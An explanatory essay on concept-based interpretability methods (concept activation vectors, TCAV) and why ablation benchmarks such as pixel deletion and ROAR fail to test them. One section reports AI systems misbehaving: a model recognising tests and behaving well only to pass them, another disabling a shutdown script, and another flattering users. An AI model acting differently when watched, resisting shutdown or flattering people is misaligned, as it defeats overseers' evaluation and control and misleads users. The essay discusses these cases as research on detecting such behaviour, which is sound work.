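# Explaining AI models through human concepts, and why common interpretability benchmarks do not test it

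## What does it mean to explain a model by concepts?

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained machine-learning model gives the outputs it gives. Most current models are neural networks, which compute their outputs through long chains of arithmetic. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numbers in that arithmetic, and nobody can read the reason for an output directly from them. Some interpretability methods score each part of the input, such as each pixel of a photograph. Concept-based methods instead estimate how much the output is affected by properties that people have words for, such as colour, texture or gender. Checking whether these explanations are correct is a separate problem, because the usual tests were developed for pixel scores.

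A classifier might take a microscope image of lymph-node tissue and return a score for cancer. A pathologist would want that score to depend on the cells, especially their shape. But if the cancerous training images came from a different scanner and had slightly higher contrast than the healthy ones, contrast would also predict the label, and nothing in the training procedure would favour cell shape over contrast. The classifier would do well on test images from the same source but might do badly at a hospital with another scanner. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) deliberately built a classifier with this flaw to test explanation methods.

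Hospitals differ in how they process and stain tissue and in which scanners they own, so their images vary in colour and intensity. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) reports that even large models pre-trained on tissue images can give different outputs for the same piece of tissue depending on the machine that scanned it. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026), Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues trained classifiers on top of six such models, varying the link between diagnosis and hospital in the training data from none to the strongest possible. The test slides had no such link. Accuracy fell as the link in the training data grew stronger, substantially in most cases, and a standard statistical correction for hospital differences made the overall result worse in 34 of 48 configurations. The experiment shows that classifiers can use hospital differences as a shortcut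 to the diagnosis, but because the researchers created the link themselves, it does not show how often this happens in clinics. It also does not identify which image property distinguishes the hospitals, which could be stain colour, contrast, sharpness or some mixture.

### Pixels and concepts

Suppose a developer asks why a tissue image got a high cancer score. A saliency map (also called feature attribution) scores each input element, here each pixel, by its importance to the output, and is usually drawn as a heat map over the image. It might highlight a cluster of dark nuclei. A concept explanation could be "higher contrast raises the cancer score". The heat map is consistent with that explanation, but also with the more innocent one that the model is responding to the shape of the nuclei. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that even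 a correct saliency map shows "where" and not "what".

A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise, such as stripes, image contrast or a job applicant's education, but researchers have not agreed on a precise definition. The review *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) lists several, including any notion that natural language can describe, a meaningful region of an image, and a predicate in formal logic. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) says that a precise definition is not easy and lists desirable properties instead. Examples of a concept should be meaningful on their own and mean the same thing to different people. They should also look alike and differ from examples of other concepts. Finally, the concept should be necessary for predicting the class correctly.

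The version of the definition by Poeta and colleagues, quoted in the 2024 review, includes that requirement of importance. Under this version, if contrast doesn't matter to the model, it isn't a concept. This is a problem for testing explanation methods, because a test needs to include some concepts that don't matter to the model and check whether the method identifies them as unimportant.

Semantic interpretability means explaining a model by how concepts affect its output. Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2019), in *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models*, use the phrase more broadly, for efforts in many fields to make AI systems understandable, including fuzzy logic and the representation of word meanings as vectors. Pfau and colleagues tie it to one measurable quantity, concept sensitivity, which is how much the model's output changes when one concept in the input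 changes and the rest stays the same. If a small increase in contrast raises an image's cancer score from 0.62 to 0.70, and nothing else about the image has changed, the model's sensitivity to that increase is 0.08.

That figure applies to a single image. A developer may also want to know whether the classifier relies on contrast across all its cancer cases, which a figure for one image doesn't show. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two cat pictures whose saliency maps both mark the ears, one more brightly than the other. To judge how important ears are to the class "cat", a user would have to go through the maps picture by picture and form an impression. A summary of the whole dataset can also mislead about individual images. If contrast strongly raised the model's output in half the images and strongly lowered it in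 the rest, the summary could show no effect.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what drives the model. It is plausible if it seems right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often conflate the two. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case.

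In the tissue example, the more plausible explanation may be the less faithful one. A heat map over the nuclei is highly plausible to a pathologist, who would have looked there anyway, and it will reassure her even if the model is relying on contrast. "Higher contrast raises the cancer score" sounds absurd as medicine, but if it is faithful, it is the more valuable explanation because it exposes the fault.

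Faithfulness is hard to establish because nobody can observe a network's reasons and compare them with the explanation. Researchers rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with conclusions that can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg add that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any explanation simpler than the model loses information, and they call for judging faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no. Concept sensitivity can be judged this way because it is a number, so anyone who can measure the true change in output can calculate an explanation's error.

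### From examples to a concept activation vector

Much later work builds on a method by Kim and colleagues. As an image passes through a network, each layer turns it into a new list of numbers, called the layer's activations. No number in that list is labelled as a concept such as contrast, so they look for a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to it.

The analyst starts by collecting images that show the concept and images that do not, say a hundred tissue images with strong contrast and a hundred chosen at random. The network does not need to have been trained with contrast as a label, and the examples do not have to come from its training data. Kim and colleagues got a usable result for the class "dumbbell" with 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. Pfau and colleagues used 100 to 300 examples and compared each concept with other concepts instead of random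 images.

The analyst then runs every image through the network as far as one chosen layer and records that layer's activations. If the layer has *m* numbers, each image becomes a point in a space of *m* dimensions, and the two sets of images become two clouds. The analyst next trains a linear classifier, a small separate model that learns to tell the clouds apart with a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in more). The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the normal to that boundary, the arrow at right angles to it that points to the side where the concept is. The network stays unchanged throughout.

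Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and their average activations are (3, 1) for high-contrast images and (1, 1) for random images. The simplest way to compute a CAV is to subtract the random average from the high-contrast average, without training a classifier. This gives (2, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to length one, so in this layer more contrast means more activity in the first neuron. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) also finds that subtracting averages is the most stable method for a given amount of computing.

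The linear classifier typically separates the two clouds with 80 to 95% accuracy, according to Nicolson and colleagues. High accuracy shows only that the layer encodes the concept. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from whether the network uses the concept for its prediction. A layer may well encode the scanner clearly even though later layers do not use that information.

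### From the vector to a score

To find out about use, Kim and colleagues ask what would happen to the output if the activations moved a very small distance along the CAV. Write *f*(*x*) for the activations of image *x* at the chosen layer, *v* for the CAV, and *h* for the rest of the network, from that layer up to the raw score for the class. The directional derivative is

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

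The gradient ∇h gives the rate at which the class score changes with each activation, and its dot product with the concept's direction gives the rate of change along that direction. In the two-neuron layer, suppose the gradient for one cancer image is (0.4, −2). The second neuron has a much stronger effect on the score, but the contrast arrow (1, 0) does not involve it, so S(x) = 0.4 × 1 + (−2) × 0 = 0.4. For this image, a small step in the contrast direction raises the cancer score. Gradient-based saliency maps also use derivatives of the class score, but they take them with respect to each pixel instead of along a named concept's direction, as the CAV method does.

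Testing with CAVs, or TCAV, turns these derivatives into one figure for a class. The TCAV score is the share of the class's examples whose directional derivative is positive:

TCAV = (number of examples in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of examples in the class)

Here are five cancer images with invented derivatives for the contrast concept. The second run repeats the analysis with new random comparison images, so its CAV is slightly different.

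| Cancer image | Derivative, run 1 | Positive? | Derivative, run 2 | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.90 | yes | +0.88 | yes |
| B | +0.40 | yes | +0.41 | yes |
| C | +0.02 | yes | −0.01 | no |
| D | −0.01 | no | −0.02 | no |
| E | −0.30 | no | −0.29 | no |
| TCAV score | | 3/5 = 0.6 | | 2/5 = 0.4 |

A score near 1 means the concept pushes nearly every example towards the class, a score near 0 means it pushes nearly every example away, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. As expected, Kim and colleagues found that stripes mattered to an image classifier's "zebra" class and red mattered to its "fire engine" class.

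The table also shows a weakness of the TCAV score, which counts only the sign of each derivative. Image A, with +0.90, weighs as much as image C, with +0.02. Kim and colleagues note this and say that one could use a measure that takes size into account. No derivative moved by more than 0.03 between the two runs, yet the score went from mildly positive to mildly negative. Wenkmann and Garreau report the same problem in practice, with a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They prove that the CAV stabilizes as the number *N* of random images grows, with its variance shrinking in proportion to 1/*N*. The TCAV score need not stabilize, because derivatives at or near zero keep changing sign however precise the CAV becomes.

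There are two proposals for dealing with this. Wenkmann and Garreau support the original practice of dividing the random images among several runs and averaging the scores, which reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs. Schnoor and colleagues prefer to use all the images to compute a single, more precise CAV, and to replace each yes or no with Φ(αS). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero, and α sets how steeply it rises. With α = 10, chosen only for illustration, the five images above score 0.61 in the first run and 0.58 in the second, so the jump nearly disappears.

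Random images with nothing in common will also produce a meaningless CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time, and accept a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ reliably from 0.5. Pfau and colleagues later argued that this test is too lenient.

### Whether the arrow means what its label says

A stable TCAV score can still be wrong, because concept sensitivity, as defined above, concerns a change in the image, while TCAV moves the activations partway through the network and assumes that this approximates the effect of more contrast. Pfau and colleagues partly fixed this with their own method, RCAV, which takes a step of definite length along the CAV and records the actual change in the class probability. This captures the nonlinear response of the layers above, which a derivative treats as linear.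 The step also gives a usable figure for each image, so RCAV can explain single predictions, which they say TCAV could not. The layers below remain a problem for any method that uses CAVs. As Pfau and colleagues explain, the estimate is reliable only if raising an image's contrast shifts its activations in roughly the direction of the CAV, and users ordinarily don't have the altered image they would need to check this.

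The label on a CAV can also be misleading. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial images in which triangles were the only red shapes, and then examined the class "striped triangles". Red is irrelevant to that class, yet it got a high TCAV score. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so it was probably not relying on red. The CAV for red pointed partly in the direction for triangle, a condition they call entanglement. The same could happen in a pathology lab if the high-contrast slides were also the ones with a particular stain. The choice of layer matters too. In another of their tests, a cross shape had a positive influence on a class when measured at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although both layers encoded shapes accurately.

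The user therefore gets a number between 0 and 1 but has no obvious way to tell whether it is right. Research on stability cannot provide a way. Wenkmann and Garreau say that their analysis does not determine which way of computing CAVs works best in practice, because such comparisons are difficult without a known right answer.

### The 2021 complaint

In 2021, Pfau and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had published a benchmark for comparing semantic interpretability methods. They dismissed existing benchmarks for interpretability in general in a single sentence, as "not directly relevant to semantic interpretability use cases".

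They had two kinds of test in mind. An ablation benchmark removes the inputs or components that an explanation calls important and measures how far the model's performance falls. The version they mention also retrains the model after the removal. A robustness test checks whether an explanation stays the same under changes that should not matter. They count deliberate attacks on the explanation, randomisation of the model and perturbation of the input as robustness tests. This grouping is rough, because randomising a model's weights should change an explanation, and the work they cite for input perturbation, by Samek and colleagues, is effectively an ablation test. It overwrites regions of an image in order of their importance and tracks the fall in the class score.

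The paper gives no argument for this sentence, but the rest of the text suggests one. People use these methods to find out whether a model relies on sound features or on noise, so a benchmark should measure how well a method answers that question. This requires knowing a concept's true effect on the model's output, which neither family of benchmarks provides. Contrast is not confined to particular pixels, so blanking out the image where the heat map is brightest does not produce the same tissue at lower contrast. A method that always reported "contrast has no effect" would be perfectly robust but wrong every time about the flawed tissue classifier.

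Pfau and colleagues had an interest in finding the existing benchmarks inadequate, because they were introducing their own, along with a method that did well on them. Their complaint was also about image classifiers. Others, including Wenkmann and Garreau, have since fitted concept vectors to language models, but Pfau and colleagues made no claim in their 2021 paper about how to test explanations of those models.

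## Who needs concept explanations, and what must they deliver?

Whether a benchmark is relevant depends on who will use the explanation and for what decision. A developer, a clinician, an auditor and a scientist would each want something different from a concept explanation. In *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson (2024) argues that measuring how well a method explains a model may be impossible, and that researchers should instead measure how useful the method is. This requires first naming a use and a type of user, such as an engineer debugging a model, a clinician diagnosing a patient, or a patient receiving an automated report.

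### A developer looking for a spurious cue

A spurious cue is a property that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it, like the contrast of the tissue images. Before a hospital uses the tissue classifier, its developer wants to know whether the model relies on such a cue. If it does, she can even out the contrast of the training images, collect slides from more scanners, or hold back the release. Each option costs money, so she needs to know what the cue is and how much it matters. A trained network probably responds a little to almost any change in its input, and a cue that moves the cancer score by 0.001 does not justify collecting more data.

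Many interpretability results would not help her. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) give the example of a finding that "layers 7 and 9 interact together", which is too far removed from the data to help anyone debug a failure. They consider translating internal signals into meaningful concepts a critical bottleneck.

CAV methods do give her a named concept, but only if she thought of it beforehand and collected examples of it. Nicolson presents a variant, TextCAVs, that needs no example images of the concept. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and learns a linear map from CLIP's internal activations to those of the model under examination. The developer types a phrase, CLIP turns it into a vector, and the map converts that vector into one in the examined model's activation space. As in TCAV, a directional derivative then gives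 the model's sensitivity to the concept. Nicolson applies TextCAVs to a chest X-ray classifier and also reports, for each diagnosis, the share of training images that show a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. If devices are more common with one diagnosis, a classifier can score well by detecting the device.

Typing phrases takes little effort, so a developer might test hundreds of concepts, which makes false alarms a serious problem. If two of 200 concepts matter and the method flags both, plus 5% of the others, she gets about ten false alarms along with the two real cues.

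### A clinician deciding about one patient

When a model gives a slide a cancer score of 0.70, a pathologist can accept the result, override it or order another test. To decide, she needs to know what the score depends on. Orgad and colleagues make the same point about radiologists, who need to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, "not which pixels activate".

For the pathologist, the size of the effect matters because it can change whether a patient is referred. In the earlier example, a small increase in contrast raised a score from 0.62 to 0.70. If the laboratory refers every case above 0.65, that increase caused the referral. For another patient, the same effect might raise the score from 0.85 to 0.93, and the referral would go ahead either way. The average effect over all patients would also be 0.08, so the pathologist could not use it to determine whether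 contrast changed her patient's referral. She also needs to know the direction of the effect, because if an unusual stain lowers the score, a low score should not reassure her.

Orgad and colleagues mention benchmarks that check whether explanations correspond to concepts that experts already use, such as the components of a clinical score for organ failure. They treat this as a measure of whether users can understand an explanation, and say that it is independent of faithfulness. The explanation "higher contrast raises the cancer score" would probably do badly on such a benchmark even if it were true of the model. But Nicolson found that explanations that did not match how sonographers themselves decided could reduce their trust and performance.

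### An auditor checking for reliance on gender or race

An auditor must decide whether to approve a model that scores job applications or demand changes. He wants to know whether an applicant's gender changes the score when the qualifications stay the same. He mostly needs the effect across the whole dataset, but he also needs it for each type of job, because opposite effects can cancel in an average, for instance if the model favours women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs. If a rejected applicant complains, he also needs the effect on that one application. Both dataset-level and individual explanations have a basis in European law. Orgad and colleagues cite the explainability rules for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts automated decisions with significant effects on people and requires safeguards such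 as human intervention.

An auditor can do serious harm either by wrongly accusing a company of discrimination or by certifying a model that discriminates. Showing that a model does not discriminate is harder than showing that it does, because the auditor has to establish that an effect is absent. Orgad and colleagues describe the related problem of verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms as largely unsolved, even when the model's weights are public.

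The auditor can also run a simpler test by submitting the same application twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and comparing the scores. This needs no access to the model's internals, which most interpretability methods require and companies often keep secret. The test is less reliable when gender also shows in an applicant's school, hobbies or career breaks, and an explanation method could be worth the extra effort there. Researchers have tried internal methods on a similar problem in medicine. Citing work by Ahsan and colleagues (2025), Orgad and colleagues say that activation patching may reveal when a language model relies too heavily on a patient's demographic details. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes in the output.

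### A scientist learning what a model has found

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for concept vectors in its activations that might correspond to ideas human players did not have. According to Orgad and colleagues, this work produced new chess concepts that can be taught to grandmasters. They mention similar work by the company Goodfire, which found biologically relevant structure inside Evo 2, a large model from the Arc Institute.

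This use fits poorly with the definition of a concept as a property that a person can name and recognise, because at the start nobody has a name for the concept. The player has to learn it from examples, and the natural test is whether she then chooses better moves. Faithfulness matters less to her than to the auditor, because she benefits from playing better even if AlphaZero chooses its own moves for other reasons. But a researcher who claims to have discovered a concept that AlphaZero uses needs a faithful explanation.

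### Five requirements

A concept explanation has to meet five requirements to serve these users, though not every user needs all five in full.

1. **It names a concept the user can act on.** This depends on the user as well as on the concept. The developer can correct for contrast in the training data and the pathologist can discount a score, but a patient who reads "high contrast" in an automated report can do little with it.
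2. **It gives the direction and size of the effect.** The developer, clinician and auditor all need both. A TCAV score, which ignores size, cannot distinguish a cue that moves every score by 0.001 from one that moves every score by 0.2. The chess player can do without a precise size if the concept improves her play.
3. **It works for single cases, whole datasets or both, as the decision requires.** The clinician needs the first, the developer usually needs the second, and the auditor needs both.
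4. **It reports no effect where there is none.** TCAV failed this requirement when it gave red a high score for Nicolson and colleagues' striped triangles.
5. **It improves a decision over cheaper tools.** For the auditor, the cheaper tool is swapping names on applications. For the developer, it may be a table of the classifier's accuracy at each hospital.

A simple measure of success can fail to test the second and fourth requirements. A method could find every spurious cue by reporting large effects for every concept, or avoid all false positives by reporting no effects. A benchmark therefore has to include both concepts that affect the model's output and concepts that do not.

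### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who also led the work on TCAV, distinguished three ways to evaluate an explanation method, based on how closely the test resembles the method's real use.

An application-grounded evaluation gives real users the real task. For example, pathologists would diagnose cases with and without concept explanations, and researchers would compare their errors. A human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task. Students might see explanations of two classifiers and have to say which one relies on contrast. A functionally grounded evaluation replaces people with a proxy, a computed number that is supposed to indicate whether the explanation would be useful.

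Researchers can easily calculate proxies for thousands of explanations, but a good score means little until someone has shown that the proxy tracks success at a real task. A method also tends to do well on the proxy its designers had in mind. Ablation benchmarks and robustness tests are proxies, and so is the test Pfau and colleagues wanted, which compares an estimated concept effect with the true one. Their complaint was therefore about which proxy to use, and it would apply even to researchers who don't plan to run studies with people.

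One way to choose a proxy is to work backwards from the use. "Debugging" is too vague to test, but a developer can test something as specific as whether an explanation helps her find out if a tissue classifier relies on scanner contrast. She can first check whether ordinary tools already answer that question. If they don't, she can pick methods meant to provide the information she needs, such as one that estimates the effect of contrast. A heat map would need the additional assumption that a bright region means the classifier relies on a particular property of that region.

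The researchers can then train some classifiers on data where contrast predicts the diagnosis and others on data where it does not, and verify which ones learned the cue. An automatic test checks whether each method's explanations distinguish the classifiers that learned the cue from those that did not. This test is a proxy for the developer's task that does not involve developers, and it helps locate failures. If the explanations distinguish the two groups but developers who see them still pick the wrong classifiers, the problem is in how people read the explanations. If the explanations do not distinguish the groups, presenting them better will not help. And if the methods that score well on a proxy also help developers most, later studies of the same use can rely on that proxy with more confidence.

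### Judging interpretability by what people can do with it

Orgad and colleagues go further in their May 2026 position paper and argue that usefulness should be a central criterion for all interpretability research. They call work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. They define actions as human decisions that would not have happened without the insight.

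They grade actionability on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely a paper specifies the action, from "This could inform safety research" at the low end to exact instructions with implementation details at the high end. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works. A study that suggests a very specific change to a model's training without testing it is high in concreteness but low in validation. They rate the AlphaZero work high on both.

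Different people can take different actions, and Orgad and colleagues set out what five audiences need:

| Audience | Example of an action | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Select training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points; methods for changing behaviour |
| Deployment engineers | Debug failures in a particular application | Explanations of the model's errors |
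| Domain experts | Check the model's reasoning; change a workflow | Explanations in terms of their own field |
| End users | Trust or override an output | A broad rationale in everyday terms; controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

The table fits the uses above fairly well, though its last row is too narrow for an auditor handling an individual complaint.

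The most demanding proposal from Orgad and colleagues is to compare interpretability methods with standard techniques such as prompting (changing the instructions a model receives) and fine-tuning (training it further on selected examples). Researchers often compare interpretability methods only with each other, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". In AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, prompting and fine-tuning often did better than interpretability methods. But prompting and fine-tuning are alternatives for someone who wants to change a model's behaviour. The pathologist and the auditor want to find something out, so for them interpretability methods should be compared with other ways of finding out, such as editing the input.

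Orgad and colleagues report some evidence of a problem in the field. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. Some of their own examples of success are weaker than others. To illustrate the value of deciding when to trust a model, they cite a system that cut costs by up to 98% while matching GPT-4's performance, but they explain in an appendix that the system used a separate scoring function rather than interpretability techniques directly.

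A useful explanation can still be false, so its truth must also be tested. Suppose a method wrongly identifies stain colour as something the developer's classifier relies on, and she responds by collecting slides from ten more hospitals. The new slides vary in contrast too, so the classifier improves. She took a concrete action and got a measurable improvement, but the false explanation may mislead her next time. Conversely, the auditor may receive a correct report that gender has no effect and approve a model he would have approved anyway. On a strict reading of Orgad and colleagues' definition, this was not an action, although he had good reason to want the report. Their criteria do include faithfulness, along with whether an intervention leaves unrelated behaviour intact.

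### The pragmatic approach and the defence of curiosity

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Neel Nanda and colleagues, makes a similar case with a narrower goal. The team's stated priority is for artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broadly human-level abilities or more) to go well, while Orgad and colleagues also count improvements in ordinary performance. The post recommends choosing a meaningful intermediate goal, which it calls a "North Star", and then a proxy task that gives objective feedback on today's models. It advises researchers to try the simplest methods first and turn to complicated ones only if those fail.

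The team had learned this partly from its own work on sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few components, each of which researchers hope will have a clear meaning. Researchers measured progress by how accurately the components reproduced the activations and how few of them were needed. Google DeepMind reports that these figures improved but it was unclear what the improvement meant. The team learned more from specific tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on these components would perform better on unfamiliar data, which proved largely false. The team gave the method lower priority but still considered it useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model. As in the 2021 complaint, a benchmark had measured a technical property whose connection to any use was uncertain.

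A case from Anthropic shows how a concept can lead to an action. Tests of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found a misalignment rate of 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers found a direction in its activations for the concept "this is a test" by comparing a single pair of prompts, much as the simplest CAV compares two averages. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The figure is informative only if the subtraction removed the model's awareness of the test without disturbing much else. The post lists such side effects as a core difficulty.

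In another case, simple methods were enough. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning, hypothesized that conflicting instructions had confused it, and tested this by stating in the prompt that shutdown took priority. The model then always complied, and nobody had to examine its activations. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes a similar example from OpenAI. GPT-4o had begun to flatter users to an extreme degree, and as far as is publicly known, the company found and fixed the problem without analyzing the model's internals. Both cases show why the fifth requirement is hard to meet.

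Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, responded to the Google DeepMind post at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. He compared the field today to Venetian glassmaking during its transformation in the 17th century. Orgad and colleagues summarise him as defending research driven by curiosity because nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful insights. They say that they do not disagree, because they want the field to track actionability without requiring it of every project.

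The history of the field gives Bau some support. Potts notes that the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in the text, led to better designs for another type of model. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2021 study of how language models store information as an example of work with no concrete action, yet it later helped researchers develop methods for editing what a model has learned. But successes like these are easy to pick out afterwards, and someone deciding between the two approaches would need to know how many other curiosity-driven projects produced nothing useful.

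A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* took the argument further, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical effects of their theories before coming up with them. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more modest steps. The post leaves room for exploration but recommends setting a time limit in advance, then looking for a task that can validate the findings. The team's own ambitious target is two weeks, though the post says the ideal length will vary. The post also acknowledges that its main example of the pragmatic approach, Anthropic's work on test awareness, began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The Anthropic team found objective tasks useful for checking results at the end but not particularly helpful along the way.

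*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects instead to judging interpretability tools by a chosen downstream metric. The concern is reasonable, because a researcher can often improve a number without understanding why it improved. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". The detector would score very well on a benchmark made of such cases but would miss strategic deception. Google DeepMind recommends that researchers keep checking whether the task still represents the real goal, and test their understanding directly by making predictions that could turn out wrong. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the same change of direction, adds that an objective task has two purposes. It helps researchers find out whether an insight is true, and it must also represent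 something that matters, because a true insight can still be useless.

Most of this dispute is about which research deserves time and money. The dispute matters less for a method that someone already recommends to hospitals or regulators, because whoever recommends it for a decision is already claiming that it is useful. Bau's argument is a good reason for researchers to study concept vectors without knowing where they will lead, but it gives an auditor no reason to rely on them before someone has tested whether they can distinguish a model that uses gender from one that does not.

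## What do ablation benchmarks measure, and what do they miss?

A saliency map is a heat map meant to mark the pixels a model relies on. If the map is correct, destroying the marked pixels should reduce the model's performance more than destroying others. Ablation benchmarks score maps by measuring this effect. Researchers also ablate components inside models, but the benchmarks that Pfau and colleagues dismissed in 2021 remove parts of the input and were designed to compare saliency maps.

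### Deleting pixels and watching the score

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes a deletion test that many later benchmarks build on. The test divides each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranks them by their importance in the heat map. It then overwrites the squares one at a time with random pixel values, starting with the most important, and records the class score after each step. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, and repeated the process ten times to even out the effect of the random values.

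Their summary figure is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = average over all images of [ (1/(L+1)) × Σ (f(x₀) − f(xₖ)) ], summing over k = 0, 1, …, L

Here f is the class score, x₀ the intact image, xₖ the image after k squares are removed, and L the number of steps. Suppose a cancer score starts at 0.90 and drops to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30 as the first three squares are removed. The differences from the start are 0, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60, so the AOPC is 1.40/4 = 0.35. If removing squares in a random order gives 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 instead, the AOPC is 0.075, so the heat map does clearly better than chance. The AOPC uses only the heat map's ordering of the squares, so a map that gives two squares importances of 0.9 and 0.1 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49.

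Samek and colleagues compared three kinds of heat map on 5,040 images from each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the pixels, did best on all three collections. All five authors had helped invent that method, though they argue that the test does not inherently favor it. Plain gradient maps did worst, and even worse than a random order on one collection.

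Samek and colleagues attribute the gradient's poor result to a mismatch with their test. A gradient shows which changes would make the image more or less like a car, whereas the test is about which parts of the existing image support the classification "car". Concept sensitivity also measures the effect of a change, so an explanation based on it could do badly on a deletion test and still be correct.

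### The trouble with damaged images

A tissue image with a hundred squares of random noise is unlike any image in the classifier's training data. If the cancer score falls, it may be because evidence was removed or because the image is unusual, and the deletion test cannot distinguish between these causes.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and a standard network that classified 76.68% of clean test images correctly. When they blanked out 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new network from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. So most of the information needed to recognise the objects was still in the remaining tenth of the pixels,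 and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) reports the same problem when pixels are replaced with black. For several saliency methods, removing the pixels ranked most important changed the output about as much as removing random pixels, because scattered black dots disrupt a network wherever they fall. The paper instead removes the least important pixels first and favors the map that changes the output least. This avoids some of the disruption, but it tests whether a map can identify unimportant pixels, which is somewhat different from identifying important ones.

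### ROAR: remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues' own solution was to retrain every time. Their benchmark, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), has four steps:

1. Train a network on the original images and compute a heat map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the mean value of each colour channel. Do this separately for 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels.
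3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Repeat the training five times and average the results.
4. Compare this accuracy with the accuracy after removing equally many pixels at random, and after removing those picked by a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector that knows nothing about the network.

Lower accuracy indicates a better heat map. The evaluation covered 18 methods on ImageNet and two smaller collections, one of birds and one of food, and required 540 altered datasets.

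These are some of their ImageNet results with 90% of the pixels removed:

| How the removed pixels were chosen | Accuracy of the retrained network |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94% |
| At random | 63.53% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, applied to the gradient | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, applied to the gradient | 10.41% |

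The first three rows are the basic methods, which all use gradients in some form and all did worse than a random choice. Hooker and colleagues write that this held at every level of removal on all three collections, but their figures show guided backpropagation slightly ahead of random at 10% removal (by 0.36 percentage points on ImageNet). SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad compute maps for fifteen noisy copies of the image, then average the squares of the maps (SmoothGrad-Squared) or take their variance (VarGrad). Both methods beat everything else by a wide margin, and Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why.

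Retraining takes computing time, and it also means that the final accuracy comes from a different network than the one the heat maps describe. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not drop, either the removed pixels were uninformative or other pixels carried the same information.

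The second possibility is serious for a developer looking for a spurious cue. Suppose one hospital's scanner leaves a mark in the corner of each slide, and a tissue classifier relies on the mark alone. A correct heat map would highlight the corner. ROAR would then remove the mark, and the new network would learn to use cell shape instead. Accuracy would hardly fall, so the correct map would get a bad score. Srinivas and Fleuret note more generally that a retrained model can use parts of the input that the original ignored.

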